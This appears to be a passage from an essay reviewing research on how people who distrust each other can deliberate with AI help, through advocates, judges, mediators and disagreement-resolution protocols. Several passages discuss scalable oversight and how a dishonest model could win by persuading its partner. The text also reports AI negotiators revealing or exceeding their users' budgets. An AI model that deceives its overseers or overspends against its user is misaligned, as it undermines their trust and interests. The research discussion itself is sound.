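| The same notice plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI notice probably made no difference because people already knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of every group knew this, including the group that saw no notice. Learning about the chatbot's instructions cut its influence by about half. People who learned about them also thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative.

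So suspicion of a speaker's motives can greatly weaken an argument, which is a premise of the worry about Alice and Bob. But people became this suspicious only when they saw the chatbot's instructions. Those who didn't see them still moved about 13 points, even though the researchers had told everyone that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. For now, people may be more likely to trust an AI persuader too much than to stop listening to it.

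The experiment can't show whether the people who saw the instructions discounted the chatbot's arguments by the right amount. In the reservoir example, Alice shouldn't change her mind at all if the speaker would have a compelling argument whatever the truth. But this chatbot gave people facts and evidence, some of which may have been true and new to them. To test whether people discount correctly, researchers would need to use claims already known to be true or false and compare a sincere chatbot with a manipulative one.

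Disclosure could also put honest speakers at a disadvantage. People who saw the instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and favored stronger penalties for it. A campaign that lied about its chatbot's purpose might avoid this reaction and keep more of its influence, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Suspicion didn't make people end the conversation either. People who had read the instructions sent slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (an average of 3.4 versus 3.0) and spent longer talking. But everyone had to complete two rounds before continuing the survey. Outside an experiment, some might have closed the chat as soon as they read the instructions.

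## Could opposing AI advocates settle a dispute between people who distrust each other?

If Alice distrusts Bob, she will find even his good arguments hard to use, because she can't tell whether he is sincere. She might not need to know if they each had an equally able AI advocate. Each advocate would look for flaws in the other's case, and somebody would decide between them, much as in a debate. But training rewards a debater only for winning, whereas an advocate represents people who have to live with the result.

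Consider two towns on the same river. Upton has a chemical factory that employs many of its residents. Fish have been dying near Lowfield, a few miles downstream, and Lowfield blames the factory. Upton blames fertilizer from the farms in between. The towns disagree about whether the factory is polluting the river, which is a question of fact, and about who should pay for the cleanup, which is a question of value. Neither town believes the other's experts.

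### What opposing advocates could add

Suppose Upton's advocate can make a convincing case that the factory is clean, whether or not it is. Without an opponent, the case is worthless as evidence. But suppose Lowfield's advocate can expose a serious flaw in the case 80% of the time if the factory is polluting the river, and only 20% of the time if it isn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the factory was clean should be 80% sure of it if Lowfield's advocate fails to expose a serious flaw. This calculation doesn't depend on Upton's honesty, although she does have to recognize a serious flaw when Lowfield's advocate points to one.

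Advocates may also find more evidence than a neutral investigator would. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason based on pay. Suppose an investigator looks for evidence against the factory and evidence against the farms, and each search has a 50% chance of success. The authorities act only if she finds exactly one kind, and she earns a bonus only if they act. One search gives her a 50% chance of the bonus, and so do two, because a second success cancels the first, so she has no reason to do the second search. Two advocates, each paid only when the decision goes their way, would both have a reason to search. According to Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, partisans also cost less to hire than impartial experts when pay can depend on the information they provide. This argument may matter less for AI systems, since the towns could instruct one to do both searches.

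*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates for herself (the inquisitorial procedure) with one who hears both parties (the adversarial procedure). In Shin's model, hearing the parties is better even if the arbitrator would know as much as they do on average, because she can decide which of them has to prove its case.

In a simplified example, Upton has the factory's records, so if the factory is clean, Upton can prove it 90% of the time. If the factory is polluting the river, Lowfield can prove it only 30% of the time. An investigator would find proof 60% of the time in either case and would otherwise have to guess, so she would be wrong 20% of the time. An arbitrator who hears both towns can rule against Upton whenever neither has proof. If the factory is equally likely to be clean or polluting, she will be wrong only 5%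 of the time.

This advantage depends on the arbitrator knowing that Upton has better access to the evidence. If each town could find proof 60% of the time, she would learn nothing from their silence and would do no better than the investigator.

Not every model favors advocates over a neutral investigator. In Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, each party presents the evidence that suits it best, and the court bases its decision on the difference between the two. A neutral investigator instead averages all the evidence she finds. The parties know more, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither procedure is always better.

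In the 1970s, the psychologists John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and their colleagues also compared the procedures in experiments. They concluded that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts and counteracting bias, and their participants preferred it. In *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction*, Latour (1978) studied why defendants and observers found it more satisfying. He put 99 students who thought they were innocent on trial under four procedures, two with investigators and two with advocates. AI judges may benefit from advocates too. *ASP2LJ* (2025) cites several papers in which lawyers' arguments helped language models predict court judgments.

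### When one town has the better advocate

This becomes less reliable if the advocates are unequal. If Lowfield's advocate could expose a flaw in only 40% of false cases instead of 80%, a listener should be 57% sure that the factory is clean when a case survives. If she didn't know Lowfield's advocate was weak, she would still be 80% sure.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an advocate's skill affects AI judges. They took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some the same model with different settings, each ruled on pairs of opposing arguments by different models. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the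 time if skill made no difference.

The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time. The gap remained when every advocate received a summary of the arguments from the real case, so the weaker ones weren't losing only because they had missed an important point.

Judges that resist skilled advocates aren't necessarily better. Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge can seem hard to sway because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, and the 63% came from a small model, GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum. Their main experiment also gave the advocates no chance to answer each other. Replies might have helped the weaker side by letting it correct mistakes, or hurt it by giving the stronger side more opportunities. In *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulation of legal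 cases, every model did worse at arguing in court than at drafting documents, and the difference was larger for weaker models, which gives some reason to expect that replies would hurt the weaker side.

Skill also matters when AI systems negotiate. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Weaker models received 9.5% less on average when they sold to a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and paid about 2% more when they bought from it, compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller.

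People may not notice that they have the worse advocate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For items that sold more than once, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. If Lowfield had the weaker advocate, its residents might be satisfied with a bad result, so satisfaction with a procedure is poor evidence that it works.

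Unlike human lawyers, AI advocates can be identical. The towns could use two copies of one model, or hold the hearing twice and swap the advocates in between. If the verdict changed after the swap, it would depend more on the advocate than on the evidence. Matching different models by general ability might not be enough, because *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the choice of provider could affect who got the better deal as much as capability differences between one provider's models did.

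If both towns use the same model, they have to trust the company that supplies it, and Lowfield might worry that the factory's owner is one of that company's biggest customers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out more generally that when both sides use the best AI persuaders, whoever builds and controls those systems gains leverage. They also note that cheap access could help small groups compete with richer ones.

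Money can still make the towns unequal. In Demougin and Deffains's model in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate, which can lead to large inequalities. AI could make arguments cheap, but someone still has to pay to collect samples from the riverbed. If only Upton can afford to, two identical advocates will have very different evidence.

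### What a loyal advocate keeps quiet

Lowfield also needs an advocate that serves its interests, and current systems sometimes fail to do this even when they aren't disloyal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), language models conceded more from a strong bargaining position than from a weak one. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models that Zhu and colleagues tested, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Some AI buyers also revealed their budgets when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price.

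Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models tended to be the least accurate. If each town chose the advocate that wins most often, both might end up with advocates that make more false claims, which the other side would have to catch.

Perfectly loyal advocates cause a different problem, because they may have good reasons to withhold evidence. A right of reply can make this worse, even though it seems like a safeguard. *Rules of Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2008) showed how in an experiment with 165 people, mostly undergraduates. In each round, a listener had to pick a whole number from 0 to 10. The right number for her was either 0 or 10, but she didn't know which. One speaker wanted her to pick 0 and another wanted her to pick 10. Each could argue for their number or send an empty message.

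If an argument matched the listener's right number, she learned the number. If it didn't match, she learned only that someone's argument had failed, and in one version she couldn't tell which speaker had made it. Each person earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between the listener's choice and the number that person wanted (for the listener, her right number). If nobody made an argument, her safest choice was 5, which gave everyone 75 tokens. The table shows what a speaker would earn on average if the listener chose sensibly.

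| | The other speaker is silent | The other speaker argues |
|---|---|---|
| You argue | 87.5 | 50 |
| You stay silent | 75 | 37.5 |

If both speakers must decide at the same time, each does better by arguing, whatever the other does. But if they take turns for as long as either wants to continue, a speaker who argues can expect a reply, and her average falls from 75 to 50. Both speakers therefore do better by staying silent, and the listener learns nothing.

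People behaved roughly as this predicts. They made their argument 67.1% of the time when they spoke simultaneously, but when they took turns, the first speaker did so 34.7% of the time, a share that fell to 20% in the last five rounds. In those rounds, listeners got the information they needed in 65.9% of simultaneous debates and 42.5% of open-ended ones. In another version, listeners knew who had made each argument, so they learned as much from a failed argument as from a successful one. Speakers then argued only about a third of the time under either rule.

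The two towns could be in a similar position. A test of the riverbed might make one of them pay for everything, and both might prefer to split the bill without finding out. Their advocates would serve them best by never asking for the test, and people who fish in the river would never learn what was in it. Debaters in a zero-sum game wouldn't do this, because no outcome is better for both of them than a decisive verdict.

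The towns could require both advocates to submit all their evidence at the same time, and then let each reply only to criticize the other's evidence. Dickson and colleagues didn't test this rule. Their speakers also couldn't lie, so the experiment doesn't show how often a right of reply would expose false claims.

### Who would judge?

If both towns share one judge, each side's evidence has to persuade someone who isn't on that side. But the towns have to agree on the judge, and they may distrust her for the same reasons they distrust each other. A local judge might have a cousin at the factory. A judge from far away would know less about the river and so depend more on the advocates. An AI judge would have no personal ties to either town, but neither town can easily check how its developers trained it. If the towns chose a publicly available model, the richer town could test arguments on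 it thousands of times and learn which ones fool it.

A mixed panel, with three members from each town, would avoid the need to find a neutral person. But if everyone sided with their own town, the vote would be three to three. A seventh member added to break the tie would in effect be the single judge.

A panel becomes useful when someone votes against their own town. Suppose a panelist from Lowfield would blame the factory 95% of the time if it were polluting the river, and 70% of the time if it weren't. If she blames the factory, someone who was 50% sure it was polluting should become only 58% sure. If she clears it, they should become 86% sure that it isn't polluting. But her neighbors may conclude that Upton's persuasive AI system manipulated her into clearing it. The towns would then distrust their own representatives as well as each other.

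The third option is for each town to judge for itself, with its own AI adviser to check the other side's claims. Neither town has to accept an outsider's authority. A good adviser could also be very useful in private. For example, it might tell Upton's council that the factory is almost certainly to blame and that the town should settle before Lowfield finds the proof.

But Upton's residents would wonder whether the council had told the adviser to defend the factory. If each adviser argued for its own town, each town would hear mainly what it already believed, as in Innocenti's model of rival news sources. Even with honest advisers, the towns could reach opposite conclusions and have no way to decide which was right. Each would probably see the other's conclusion as more evidence of bad faith.

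For the question about the factory, a single judge seems the best of the three if she can order tests. Both towns could watch someone collect the water samples, and each could send a sealed half of every sample to a laboratory of its choice. The choice of judge matters less when the verdict depends more on results like these.

### Who should pay?

Suppose the tests show that the factory is responsible. Lowfield says Upton should pay because it has enjoyed the factory's jobs and taxes for decades. Upton says the factory's owner should pay, and that Lowfield should contribute because it bought the factory's products cheaply and never objected. Advocates can still help establish facts, such as how much tax Upton received and what its council knew, but they can't prove how much weight each consideration deserves.

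A judge who rules on a dispute like this largely applies her own values, so the choice of judge largely determines the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates between language models on 145 questions without an agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. An AI judge ruled 24 times on each question, with different debaters and the arguments in different orders. On average, 84.5% of its rulings on a question favored the same side. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The debaters' skill also mattered, since OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time.

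When Carro and colleagues let the models choose which side to argue, the models often chose the side that seemed likely to appeal to the judge, even if they had previously taken the opposite view. The towns' advocates couldn't change sides, but they could describe their clients' claims in whatever moral terms the judge seemed to favor. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, found that it is often easier to argue for the correct answer, which gives a true claim some advantage on the question of fact. There may be no such advantage on a question of value.

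The towns could negotiate instead of asking for a verdict, but distrust makes that difficult too. Suppose Lowfield would accept $4 million and thinks the most Upton would pay is either $5 million or $9 million, with equal probability. If Lowfield can make only one demand, it can ask for $5 million, which Upton would certainly accept, and gain $1 million over its minimum. Asking for $9 million would work only half the time, but would gain Lowfield an average of $2.5 million over its minimum. Lowfield therefore asks for $9 million, and half the time there is no deal, even though both towns would have preferred one.

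Upton could truthfully say that it can't afford more than $5 million, but it would say the same thing if it could afford more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that failures like this come from the parties' incentives, not from a lack of ability, so more capable AI won't necessarily prevent them. Upton could open its accounts to Lowfield's advocate, but it would have to trust the advocate not to use what it found to ask for more.

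### Why would the losing town accept the verdict?

A debate can't make the loser pay, so the towns would need a contract that a court would enforce, or they could each put money into an account that a third party controlled. They would have to do this before they knew who was likely to win, because a town that expects to lose has little reason to agree to either. If the advocates could predict the verdict accurately, the weaker side might never agree to a hearing.

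People may accept a decision against them more readily if they think the procedure was fair, and the experiments on satisfaction suggest that having an advocate helps. But the losing town could always say that the other side had a better advocate. Given what Suttle and Lillis found, that might be true even if the verdict was correct. Repeating the hearing with the advocates swapped would answer that complaint, as long as both sides had equal access to the evidence and the verdict stayed the same.

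## What else could help people who distrust each other to deliberate?

A hearing between opposing advocates needs a judge both sides accept, and it ends with a winner and a loser. Other proposals avoid the contest. Two AI systems could work together to find out why they disagree, or an AI mediator could draft a statement both sides accept. People who distrust each other could also think separately before talking, agree not to manipulate each other, or look for ways to prove they are sincere.

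### Finding the exact point of disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which two AI models try to settle a disagreement themselves. In each turn, the models look for the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question that their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

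The tasks were 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, medicine and law. Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of models and kept only questions on which the models in a pair disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the comparison debates, each model had to keep defending its first answer. The table shows the judges' average accuracy.

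| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Each model argues separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than a coin toss between the two models' answers. A judge who always believed the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than with disagreement resolution. But a judge may not know which model is more accurate. On questions balanced so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still averaged about 59%, compared with 42% for debate.

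The judge contributed little to these results. The models agreed on about 98% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in all but two cases. On about a third of the questions, both models settled on the wrong answer, so neither was left to object. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. GPT-4o was especially easy to persuade. It adopted its partner's answer 86% of the time, moving from wrong to right in 50% of cases and from right to wrong in 36%. Stronger judges could follow a dispute better, and they did slightly better with debate.

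The gains also depend on both models following their instructions and reasoning honestly, as Jiang and colleagues assume. They say that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model, but it may be less so, because the opponent keeps objecting until the end. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model wins as soon as it persuades its partner, and GPT-4o often gave up a correct answer even when its partner was only mistaken, not dishonest.

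People can also look for a crux, which may be something they can check. The two towns on the river might find that their dispute about the factory depends on a single water test. But each side has to believe that the other will admit to being wrong, and people who distrust each other doubt that.

### An AI mediator

A mediator can help people who aren't ready to cooperate directly. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works as follows:

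1. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. People rank the most successful drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system then revises it, and they vote again.

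In one experiment, a member of each group also acted as a mediator. People preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

People's opinions also moved closer together. In the first of three main sets, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions, with no mediator, did not converge. Groups seemed to converge just as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator at all.

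The machine's statements reflected the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues got similar results with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change, which suggests that mediation may have the least effect on the most entrenched views. The participants in all these experiments had little at stake, and the researchers had avoided questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the results are better evidence about disagreement than about distrust.

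The 2024 paper says that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. The machine also can't check facts, so if people's opinions are ill-informed, its statement may be too. It could help the two towns look for a fair way to split the cleanup cost, but it couldn't tell them whether the factory was to blame.

### What happened after 2024

Tessler, Evans and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, wrote in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that researchers had done relatively little to test whether language models help people deliberate. They warned that a system trained to win approval from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. They also acknowledged that people who never speak to each other may not develop trust or empathy, and that a policy with broad support may fail without trust between the people who have to carry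 it out. This is a serious weakness for Alice and Bob, who could approve the same document and still distrust each other as much as before.

Other critics, several of them summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), question the aim of reaching agreement. Volpe argued in 2025 that training a system to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organized around consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that choices about training data and how to combine opinions already contain a view of what deliberation is for. A blog post in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepted the 2024 findings but argued that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

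Some systems require less agreement or less work from participants. On the platform Pol.is, people vote on short statements, and the software groups people with similar votes to show where they agree and disagree. Nobody has to accept a common text. People using a mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates this work to AI representatives. People who distrust each other would then also have to trust their own representatives.

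### Who has to trust the mediator?

Everyone who uses a mediator has to trust it. People write to the Habermas Machine privately, so Bob can't aim his arguments directly at Alice, but Alice depends on whoever runs the machine. She can tell whether a statement reflects her own opinion, but not whether it reflects Bob's. She can vote against it, but only by voting for another draft the machine has selected.

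Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards a position because the machine had shown them more statements on that side, and found no evidence of this. They were checking for accidental bias in their own system, so we can infer little about what a company or government could do if it wanted a particular result.

According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English. They suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their votes and letting them correct any errors. Alice could then check the prediction of her own vote, though she would still have to rely on Bob to check the prediction of his.

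Bob might not be honest with the mediator either. If a system adds up how strongly people feel, it rewards them for exaggerating. The Habermas Machine avoids some of this by using rankings, so someone who hates a draft can do no more than rank it last. But the revised statements gave the minority extra weight, and someone who knew this might write harsher criticisms than he believed.

Mediation is harder to check in large groups. If a machine summarizes 1,000 opinions, nobody can easily tell whether it has invented some of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recognize this as a problem of scalable oversight and mention debate as a possible solution, so debaters might one day help to supervise a mediator. They also suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters.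 Alice could follow what happened to her opinion through three statements.

### Thinking separately and meeting again

Christiano suggested in his 2021 post that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, before coming back together. Neither would need to trust the other's arguments in the meantime, because neither would be listening to them. They might still have other dealings, but Christiano didn't think they could really learn from each other.

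Coming back together could be difficult, because either of them might have decided to treat the other as an enemy while they were apart. Christiano thought it could then be very hard to negotiate in good faith. He suggested that they could share details of their history, or that each could join a new community created for this purpose in a way the other trusted. He called these approaches exotic. A history would be good evidence only if Bob couldn't leave out the incriminating parts or have an AI system invent a better one, so they would probably have to agree on how to keep records before they separated.

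The balance of power might also change while they were apart. At first, neither knows who will end up with more influence, so both have a reason to promise to treat the other with respect. If Alice becomes much more powerful, she will have less reason to do so. They could quickly reach a detailed agreement before that happens, but this would rush the thinking they had separated to protect.

Christiano suggested, among other things, that people who distrust each other could make a minimal agreement to avoid finding out who was winning until they had reached a better agreement. He admitted that he had no real solution, though this problem worried him less than persuasion did.

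### Agreeing not to manipulate

Christiano also suggested that Alice and Bob could agree not to race ahead of each other or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such rules, or it could divide into communities with their own agreements. He thought people might need to act early if they suspected someone was manipulating the rules to gain power.

He expected some people to resist limits on persuasion. Such limits are bad for anyone who can afford a lot of advertising or whose views sound best in a shouting match, and these people might use their advantages to block them.

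Wei Dai replied that somebody would first have to define manipulation and work out how to enforce the agreement. He said that in a sane civilization many people would already be studying this, but almost nobody was. Manipulation is hard to define. If the agreement prohibited only false statements, Bob could still mislead Alice by choosing which true facts to tell her. If it also prohibited leaving out anything important, Alice and Bob would have to agree on what was important, and they might disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about other things.

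Alice and Bob could instead limit something easier to observe, such as the length of messages, so that they wouldn't have to define manipulation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems lost their advantage over coached human debaters when the AI systems had to write at roughly human length and speed. Alice and Bob could also show each other the instructions they had given their AI systems. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw a chatbot's instructions were much less influenced by the chatbot.

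Limits like these would still need enforcement. Alice can count the words in a message, but Bob could show her one set of instructions and use another. It would be even harder for her to tell whether he was secretly developing a more capable system. Christiano expected all of this to be messy and wished he had a better account of how people could deliberate well anyway.

### Why a promise isn't enough

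Even people who want to keep an agreement may break it if they expect others to. Political philosophers call this the assurance problem. *When Public Reason Fails Us* (Kogelmann and Stich, 2016) discusses how it affects public officials in the just society imagined by the philosopher John Rawls. These officials want to follow their society's shared principles of justice, but only if they are confident that other officials will too.

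Alice and Bob may be in a similar position. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each can argue in good faith or try to manipulate the other.

| | Bob argues in good faith | Bob manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues in good faith | Alice gets 3 | Alice gets 0 |
| Alice manipulates | Alice gets 2.5 | Alice gets 1 |

Bob's payoffs follow the same pattern. If Alice were sure that Bob would argue in good faith, she would too, because she would get 3 rather than 2.5. If *p* is the probability that Bob argues in good faith, her average payoff is 3*p* from good faith and 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*) from manipulation. She should choose good faith only if *p* is more than two thirds.

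Bob could promise to argue in good faith, but he would make the same promise if he planned to manipulate Alice, because he would then get 2.5 if she believed him and only 1 if she didn't. His promise is cheap talk, so it gives her no reason to raise *p*.

On an influential reading of Rawls, officials can reassure each other by using public reason, which means defending their decisions with reasons that all citizens could accept. Kogelmann and Stich think that talking this way is too easy to show commitment. They also say that it is hard to tell when someone is giving a public reason, and that requiring public reason conflicts with the variety of reasonable views people hold.

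Kogelmann and Stich argue that it works better to defend a shared rule to each group with reasons from that group's own outlook, which they call convergence discourse. They describe it as a costly signal and conclude that a more diverse society can solve the assurance problem more easily. This makes sense if the signal is costly because understanding how other people think takes effort, since a diverse society has more outlooks to understand.

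AI may remove much of the effort of appealing to someone else's values. A language model can write a Catholic, libertarian or socialist case for the same policy in a few seconds, so a well-informed appeal to those values no longer shows that the speaker has worked to understand them.

The theory faced objections even without AI. *Convergence's Democracy Problem* (2018) points out that voters influence their representatives, so other people can't know what a politician really gives up by using convergence discourse. She may lose nothing if her own voters like it. *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* uses formal models to study what happens when too many people stop following the rules. In these models, public reason fails completely to restore order, while convergence discourse does better but has serious limits.

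### Signals that are expensive to fake

A signal shows that Bob is sincere only if it is worth sending when he is sincere and not worth sending when he isn't. An expensive gift to Alice might not qualify, because a manipulator may have more to gain from her trust than an honest person would.

A deposit could work better. Suppose that Bob gains $5,000 if Alice believes his claim about the reservoir. He deposits $10,000 with a third party, who will give it to Alice if the reservoir doesn't provide the water he promised. If Bob is 90% sure of his claim, he expects to lose $1,000 on average, which is less than the $5,000 he gains if she believes him. If he knows the claim is false, he expects to lose all $10,000. The deposit is worth making only if he thinks the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. With a deposit of $20,000, he would have to be more than 75% sure.

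This works only if Alice has a good idea of what Bob stands to gain. If her belief were worth $50,000 to him, he would make either deposit even if he knew he was lying. An honest neighbor with little money might not be able to make one. What happens to the reservoir also has to show eventually whether he was right, and both of them have to accept the third party's decision. Nothing similar would settle whether Bob was sincere about what Alice ought to value.

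### How much trust does each method need at the start?

The table lists the methods roughly in order, starting with the one that requires the least trust in what the other side says.

| Method | What Alice has to trust at the start | What happens if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking separately | That Bob won't use the time to gain power over her | She meets a stronger and perhaps hostile Bob |
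| Costly signals | Her estimate of what Bob stands to gain, and whoever holds the deposit | She believes a manipulator who could afford the signal |
| An agreement not to manipulate | Whoever monitors and enforces it | Bob breaks it in secret |
| AI mediation | The mediator, the people who run it and, to some extent, Bob's honesty | She accepts a slanted statement as common ground |
| Disagreement resolution | That Bob will admit when he is wrong | She gives up a correct view |

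The methods that need the least trust also tend to let Alice and Bob learn the least from each other. With separation, Alice hardly has to trust Bob's words, but only because she doesn't hear them. Looking for a crux lets each use everything the other knows, but it is dangerous if only one of them is sincere.

They could therefore start with Bob putting a small deposit on a claim that they will soon be able to check. If he turns out to be right, Alice has some reason to try a mediator with him, and later perhaps to look for a crux together. A patient manipulator could behave well while the stakes were low, so one success shouldn't persuade her to trust him with everything. If he loses the deposit, she has learned early that his confidence is not very reliable.
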